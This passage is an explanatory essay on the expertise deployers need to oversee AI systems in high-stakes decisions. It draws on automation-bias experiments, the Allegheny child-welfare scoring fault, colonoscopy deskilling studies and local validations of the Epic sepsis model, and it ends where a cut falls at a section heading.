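# The in-house expertise deployers need to oversee AI systems in high-stakes decisions

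## What a deployer has to know to oversee an AI system

Hospitals, banks, police forces and welfare agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets treatment, who gets a loan, whom to investigate and who must repay benefits. Often another organisation built the system. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system in its work and is responsible for the decisions it makes with it. The *vendor* is the company that makes or sells the system. The corresponding term in European Union law is "provider", which means the company that develops the system or has it developed. A decision is *high-stakes* if it can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income or safety.

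Many laws and guidelines prescribe human oversight as a safeguard for high-stakes decisions, meaning that people monitor the system's work and can correct, override or stop it. To do that, they have to know where the system fails, and a deployer that bought its system did not learn this by building it. Overseers need some of the vendor's knowledge of how it trained the model and how the model performed in the vendor's own tests. They also need some of the deployer's knowledge of its patients, claimants or suspects, and the deployer can find out what happened to these people after the decisions.

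### Three jobs under one name

People use "human oversight" for at least three kinds of work. A reviewer checks individual outputs before they take effect, as when a nurse looks at an alert or a caseworker looks at a fraud flag. An evaluator tests how the system performs across many cases, before and after launch. And somebody decides whether to change the system, restrict its use or switch it off.

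*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar division between "real-time", "systemic" and "compliance" oversight, and applies it to a tool that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head. The radiologist who writes the report sees one patient's scan together with the tool's flag, and can ignore the flag. Senior radiologists and safety staff look across many scans over time, watching for clusters of disagreement, changes in the number of alerts, and groups of patients on whom the tool does badly. If they find any of these, they can suspend the tool or demand an update. Compliance officers and regulators hold further powers under law and contract. In this scheme, more than one group can stop the system. It makes sense to treat the decision to stop it as a separate job, because the people who can run a test may not have the power to act on the result.

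Some failures can't be seen in a single case, however careful the reviewer is. Gaube and colleagues give another example, a system that scores recorded job interviews, starting from an automatic transcript. Poor audio makes the transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager may notice one garbled transcript, but only somebody who compares scores across groups of applicants will notice that a whole group is losing out. Individual cases still need review, because an evaluator's averages can't help a patient whose bleed the tool has just missed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that when staff check only a subset of decisions after the fact, the harm may already have happened (EDPS, 2025).

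Writers disagree about how much of this counts as human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, whose account much of the later literature builds on, say that an overseer may also monitor performance or make engineering decisions, but that these tasks "are not themselves part of human oversight". The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) concentrates on the moment before an output takes effect. Gaube and colleagues count all the layers. The disagreement is partly about words, but the narrow definition carries a risk. An organisation can assign a reviewer to every case and believe it has met its duty when nobody there knows the system's error rate.

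One person can hold more than one of these jobs, and in a small organisation probably will. If several people share one job, each may leave a problem to the others. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they documented the roles in their hiring example, which had two designated overseers.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and work out what a person would need in order to reduce it reliably. They count an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold:

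- Causal power. The person can make a real difference to the system or to its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default.
- Epistemic access. The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
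- Self-control. The person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions. The person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour might meet the other three conditions and still make matters worse.

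On this account, the first three conditions are also what makes someone morally responsible for an outcome, so a deployer that gives a reviewer neither power nor knowledge cannot fairly blame the reviewer later. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

Expertise matters mainly for the second condition, epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the definition because they see it as a means to that access. A physician with long experience of a disease, for example, is more likely to recognise a wrong diagnosis. The EDPS adopts the four conditions but rewords two of them. It replaces epistemic access with access to "relevant information", which is a weaker requirement, since a caseworker can have the complete log of a decision and be unable to understand it. The EDPS makes up for this later by separately asking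 for expertise in the field, such as radiology for a system that reads MRI scans or finance for one that scores mortgage applicants. It also replaces self-control with "agency", and worries about staff who do not override the system because they fear the consequences. This brings the third condition close to the first. It is probably the more useful reading for a deployer, because fear of a reprimand is presumably a more common problem among clerks than drunkenness.

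Experts cannot correct an AI system if they have no power over how it is used, and the EDPS describes an example. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school-leavers' grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual also had an external advisory group, which had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

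Polish employment offices had a similar result for different reasons. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal right to change a job seeker's category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. As a result, what advisers knew about the job seekers they met had almost no influence on the decision.

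Overseers can also have authority without the knowledge to use it well. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country have full authority over their own decisions, but according to the EDPS they often lacked the training to interpret the scores of EPV-R, a tool that rates the risk of severe violence by a partner, and sometimes simply followed them. Even authority and knowledge together may not be enough. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, the EDPS says staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system. But their performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many staff processed them without proper review.

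Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong, affects all of these conditions. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks, and people grow careless after a long run without bad consequences. The rare errors of a good system may therefore be the hardest for a reviewer to catch, and experiments have found that specialists miss them too.

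### What each job requires a person to know

A reviewer needs above all to know the field of work, because otherwise they have no independent answer to compare with the system's. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that the role usually goes to domain experts or to people trained specifically to detect AI failures. A good reviewer has some of each group's knowledge, because AI systems make mistakes that a human colleague would not. The head-scan tool, for instance, may misread blurred images, changes left by an earlier operation, or harmless calcifications.

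A reviewer who knows these typical errors knows where to look. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI that had graded student tests, with 20 minutes for two sets of 41 answers. Participants often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that started from the AI's strengths and weaknesses, or from borderline cases. The study is small and records preferences, which are weaker evidence than a count of the errors participants caught. The EDPS likewise advises that operators see a sample of the system's past failures in training and learn how to respond to the common ones.

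An evaluator mainly needs skills in statistics and testing to choose a fair set of cases, establish the true outcomes independently of the system, and compare error rates between groups and over time. Knowledge of the field still matters, because someone has to judge which errors are harmful and which are trivial. It also helps evaluators avoid misreading simple figures. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have rightly trusted an accurate tool, or they may have stopped thinking for themselves. Evaluators can tell which only by checking what happened in the cases afterwards.

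The person who decides whether to change or stop the system has to understand what a test result implies and how the work would go on without the system, but does not need to be able to run the test. They must also know what the law requires of the deployer (in the EU, that includes assigning competent people to oversee high-risk systems). They need to know the contract too, because it determines whether the deployer may see the scores and logs, whether it may test the product and publish what it finds, who can retrain the model, and what it costs to leave. Gaube and colleagues list dependence on the vendor among the constraints on a hospital's own overseers. A hospital that cannot retrain a model can still limit its use to certain patients or turn it off.

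The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, links the jobs. It separates ordinary users from operators with the authority to suspend a system, and asks that those operators be able to do so without risk of reprisal. It also asks institutions to record and analyse every override. Those records are evidence for the decider, because under the checklist a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in production.

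All this knowledge decays. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which people who rely on an AI system get less practice at the task and so gradually lose the skill they need to oversee the system. The checklist's remedy is to test staff periodically on decisions they make without the system. These tests take staff time, and deployers often buy AI systems to save time.

### Reading a vendor's figures

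Many systems give each case a score, such as the estimated probability that a patient will deteriorate, and raise an alert or flag when the score is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold catches more positive cases but also sets off more false alarms, so raising sensitivity generally lowers specificity.

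The right threshold depends partly on how many staff a hospital has. *A Prediction Model to Identify Clinically Relevant Medication Discrepancies*, a study of a model that identifies emergency patients whose medication records probably contain an important error, examined one threshold with a sensitivity of at least 80% for hospitals with enough staff, and another with a specificity of at least 80% for hospitals without. A vendor can suggest a threshold but does not know how many staff are on each shift. The threshold also depends on what a flag leads to. *Artificial Intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI in eye surgery, argues that a surveillance tool can favour sensitivity, while a model that recommends an operation has to be right far more often when it flags a patient.

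Papers and brochures tend to quote the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the system scores a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Because it sums up performance over all possible thresholds, it gives no information about the one in use, and *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* points out that it also doesn't show how many alerts will be correct. It measures only ranking, so halving all of a model's risk estimates would leave it unchanged. Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 out of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the least helpful figure when cases are rare,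 since a system that never flagged anybody would score very well.

A reviewer who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that turn out to be true ones:

PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Prevalence is the share of true cases among everyone the system scores. It affects the fraction of flagged people who are true cases. When a condition is rare, the group without it is so large that even a small error rate in that group can produce more false flags than correct ones.

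The same relation is easier to see in odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

A vendor can measure the second bracket, which describes the system at its threshold, while the first describes the deployer's population. If the odds of the condition at a new hospital are half what they were in the vendor's test, the odds that an alert is right are also halved, even if the software performs exactly as advertised.

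### Why a good test result may not hold elsewhere

In practice the second bracket changes too. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that a clinical model that performs very well at the site where it was trained should typically be expected to do worse at a new one. Some of the causes come from how the developers ran their study, and others from how clinical data are produced, including the habits of local staff. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they already suspect an infection. A model trained there can learn to treat the order itself as a warning sign, but at a hospital that runs the test on everybody, the order no longer indicates infection. Hospitals also differ in their referral patterns, billing codes, scanners, laboratory methods and record systems, and the review *Artificial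 Intelligence in Healthcare* calls the resulting loss of performance "an expected consequence" of such differences.

*External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* tested models for appendicitis in children at a second hospital. The predictions were worse there, partly because the proportion of patients with appendicitis differed between the two hospitals. Retraining the models showed promise as a remedy. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that models from one site generally did worse at another. Correcting for differences in the patients' characteristics hardly helped, which suggests that the sites differed in other ways too. The exception was Massachusetts General Hospital, where models from two other sites did reasonably well, one of them nearly as well as the hospital's own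 model. A system is therefore likely, but not certain, to perform worse at a new site, and a deployer cannot tell from the vendor's figures alone whether it will. The deployer can find out through local validation, which means running the system on its own data and population and comparing the output with what actually happened.

A local result can also go out of date. Lasko and colleagues define a site as a place and a time, so a model that worked at a hospital can fail there a few years later. This is usually called drift, a change in a system's performance over time because people, data or practices change. Sometimes the vendor changes the system itself. Under the EDPS checklist, institutions should re-evaluate their oversight procedures with every update, because a change in the system's logic can make what staff learned about its errors obsolete.

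## Experiments on whether knowledge helps reviewers catch an AI's errors

Knowledge helped reviewers catch an AI's errors in some studies and helped much less in others. A lot seems to depend on whether the reviewer had information that the AI lacked. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in the advice that professionals receive and measuring how much worse their decisions become. One team also studied a real fault in a system that an American county used to screen reports of child abuse.

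### Experience in the field

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

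*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports results for radiologists at three levels of experience who graded mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all three groups graded about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right could not have told which of its radiologists would do better when it was wrong.

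These percentages probably don't carry over to a working clinic. The simulated system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. It isn't clear which way these differences push the result. Readers who see errors in almost a third of cases have more chances to become suspicious than readers who see them in one case in a hundred, but readers who know nothing is at stake may take less care.

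Experts did better in a smaller experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels with and without an AI's marks. Some marks were false, pointing to harmless variations in anatomy. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false marks as unremarkable when they worked alone and 23.3% when they saw the AI's findings. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts.

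The difference may arise because some advice is easier to check. A mark on a scan points to a particular vessel, where an expert may recognise a normal variant. A BI-RADS category is a conclusion about the mammogram, so checking it means more or less doing the reading again. Sánchez uses this distinction to explain why AI has helped clinicians more clearly with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but calls the explanation a hypothesis because no trial has tested it.

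Errors of omission may be even harder to catch, because there is no mark to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors, but the participants were professional readers of screening mammograms.

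In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If people are partly responding to advice regardless of its source, teaching them about AI may solve only part of the problem.

### Training in AI

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the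 other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the second group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The harm from reading a planted error was presumably larger than these averages suggest, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice and some physicians never looked at the advice.

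The trial shows that people can complete a course on critically evaluating AI output and still lose a lot of accuracy when the output is wrong. It doesn't show that such training is useless. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, and they might have done much worse.

This may be because a physician who has taken such a course might know that language models make mistakes but still be unable to tell whether a particular recommendation is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guidance on individual recommendations helps. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's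 accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light showing how far to trust the recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

All the physicians had AI training, so the gain came on top of any effect of that training. But they received the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. My guess is that the case ratings are the more likely cause, because a general figure is the same whether a recommendation is right or wrong.

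The source of the ratings matters too. Three other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into a fourth model's answer, but they may be much less able to spot mistakes the fourth model makes on its own, if all four tend to make the same ones. A hospital would need to test such a traffic light on natural errors before using it.

Reviewers can also do worse by rejecting good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Training physicians only to be suspicious of its advice would not help close that gap.

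### Professional reviewers and a biased system

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, bears on whether it helps reviewers to know about a specific flaw from the start. The researchers recruited about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking from Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for either a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken an arithmetic test and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

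The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 chose without help and 474 saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

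The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Those who chose without help tended to favour women, but those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The warning and the explanations were evidently not enough to keep the generic model's bias out of the decisions.

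Yet these people often rejected the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and found that people overrode the models partly to suit their own preferences. A reviewer who rejects the advice almost half the time could sincerely believe that the system doesn't influence them. Its influence appears only when someone compares the combined choices of many reviewers with choices made without it.

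The task was artificial, and the payments make the result harder to interpret. The generic model was more accurate by the researchers' measure (91.7% against 84.5% for loans), so a participant who wanted to earn more had a reason to use it. Real employers create similar pressures, though. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. This is a failure of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and more knowledge of the model would not necessarily fix it. The participants also asked for guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well, which only the organisation can give them.

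### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The most encouraging evidence comes from real work at a child-welfare hotline. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help the hotline's staff. When someone calls to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will later be removed from home or become the subject of another report. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

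Some time after the launch, it emerged that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, mainly because database queries were wrongly returning zeros. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the score on the screen and the corrected one. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch.

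The screeners' decisions matched the corrected scores better than the scores they had seen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. When the corrected score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Later outcomes suggest that they were right. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county went on to provide services for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others.

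The screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but afterwards they chose more high-scoring reports and fewer low-scoring ones. Among reports whose corrected score fell in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners could do this because, besides the score, they knew what the caller had told them and could look up county records on the family, including criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. The fault had corrupted the inputs to the score but not the records themselves, so a screener could see a low score beside a long history of earlier reports. The screeners had also learned to read these records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both the extra information and the earlier experience mattered, but they were studying past decisions and could not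 vary one while holding the other fixed. They also ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

This may explain much of the contrast with the mammography experiment. The radiologists had independent evidence in one sense, since they could see the mammogram, but a suggestion can still sway their judgment when an image is ambiguous. The screeners had facts that the tool had lost. A deployer that replaces the full record with a score and a short summary, perhaps to save its staff time, would remove what probably protected families in Allegheny.

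However, screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as other reports with the same displayed score. When the tool wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they still investigated in 57% of cases, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. Perhaps screeners consider missing an abused child worse than investigating a family unnecessarily. The need for a supervisor's approval also made it easier to agree with a high score than to reject it.

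Correcting individual cases is different from finding the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected it if the tool had shown the inputs behind each score. An evaluator could have found it by comparing the stored inputs with the county's records. The overrides were also a clue, because when experienced staff choose to investigate an unusual number of low-scoring reports, there is reason to check the scores, but a screener handling one call at a time would not see that pattern.

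### Whether reviewers lose their skill

If the Allegheny screeners did well because they had practised without the tool, they may do worse as that practice lapses. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, predicts that this loss of skill will grow as AI improves, because people hand more of the work to a better system. That is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin and comes mostly from one medical procedure.

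In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

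Other changes between the two periods could also explain the drop in unaided detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the association remained, but they could not adjust for everything. Another reason for caution is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier. A change in the patients could have lowered the later rates both with and without AI, whereas loss of unaided skill does not by itself explain why the rate with AI was no higher than before.

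In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and may turn their attention to other parts. This is dangerous, in their view, only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two of his co-authors reply that their study is hypothesis-generating, and call for clinical trials to test whether the effect is real.

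A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, which they performed first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

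The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would not help a deployer that never removes its system, because its reviewers would remain in the Polish doctors' position.

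The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. Doctors estimated polyp size by eye, and some of the less experienced ones did few examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also gaining ordinary experience over roughly two years, which could hide a loss of skill. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate decline remains possible. On this evidence, the periodic tests in the EDPS checklist seem reasonable, but it would be premature to assume that reviewers are losing their skill.

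### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion from earlier evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He argued that the policies also do harm, because a promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and when the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

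The mammography and language-model experiments support his doubts about reviewers, as does the hiring and lending study, in which reviewers brought biases of their own. But the Allegheny study, published two years before his article, is the best evidence against those doubts. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that people who were free to contradict the tool reduced the damage from a technical fault, which any system can develop. Under full automation, the wrong scores would have determined which families the county investigated. Claims that people cannot oversee algorithms are therefore too general.

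Much of Green's argument still holds despite this reply. The screeners had good records, relevant experience and permission to disagree, and a rule that only requires a human reviewer guarantees none of these. Gaube and colleagues, who favour human oversight, also warn that a badly designed version can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. Green's demand for evidence in advance seems the right response to both sets of results. A deployer could meet part of it by planting errors in test cases and counting how many its reviewers catch, with the same records and time pressure they have at work. This test would have missed the zeros in Allegheny, because it covers only errors that somebody thinks to plant and nobody there would have thought of them.

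## The Epic sepsis model: what hospitals found when they tested it themselves

Planted errors can show how well a hospital's reviewers handle bad advice, but not how often a purchased system gives it. Measuring that requires comparing the system's output with what happened to the hospital's own patients. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this for the Epic sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals were already using to warn staff about sepsis, and found that it performed much worse than the vendor's figures suggested.

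Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of hospital records software, released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model was part of the records software, so a hospital could start using it without paying extra.

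### The first Michigan test

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan's academic medical centre in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's information sheet.

The researchers set the alert threshold at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not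 received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. An alert could have helped these patients most, so this count may be more useful to a hospital than the AUROC.

Employees of several large health systems told STAT, a health news outlet, that the sepsis model often raised false alarms and failed to identify sepsis in advance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Nurses and doctors could see the false alarms themselves, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from the alerts alone, because a missed patient doesn't trigger an alert.

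Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that hospitals have to validate and tune the model before using it, and that the researchers had tested it without this step. The advice is sound, and Michigan's result supports it. But the need for this step also means that a hospital could not rely on the information sheet, and a hospital without evaluators had little else to judge the model by. Some hospitals told STAT that their patients benefited once they had refined the model, but that this took at least a year.

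### Two definitions of sepsis

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so an evaluator has to decide which patients count as cases and when each case began. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which are based on clinical signs such as organ dysfunction. The team also excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

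In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objects that billing practices differ between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. But he also says that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic measured how well the model predicted whether clinicians would recognise sepsis, while his team measured how well it identified sepsis before clinicians acted, which is the figure a hospital needs if it wants an early warning.

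Timing mattered even more because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record and raises the patient's score a few minutes later. At three o'clock the patient's kidneys begin to fail, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who counts every score up to three o'clock will credit the model with almost three hours' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

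University of Michigan researchers later used the records of about 77,000 patients to test how the model's measured accuracy at one hospital depended on which scores they counted. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the entire hospital stay, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The figure of 0.87 was correct, but much of it came from scores the model produced after doctors had begun to look for sepsis.

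### Different results at other hospitals

Michigan's figures did not hold at every hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives an AUROC range of 0.54 to 0.72, based on figures obtained from the study's researchers. In very sick patients, sepsis may be hard to tell apart from their other illnesses.

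A mediocre predictor can still help patients. MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poor and uninsured people, ran a randomised trial of the warnings in its emergency department. It reported that when staff could see the warnings, patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. The model also seems to have ranked patients better there than at Michigan. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test in the same department with an AUROC of 0.77, within Epic's advertised range. A hospital like MetroHealth might have been wrong to switch the model off because of Michigan's figures.

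The number of alerts could also change quickly. It rose across 24 hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, even though there were fewer patients. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* suggests that the remaining patients were sicker, or that the sudden change in patients had made the model less accurate. A hospital would have to check the outcomes to know which explanation was right.

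### Payments for using a model

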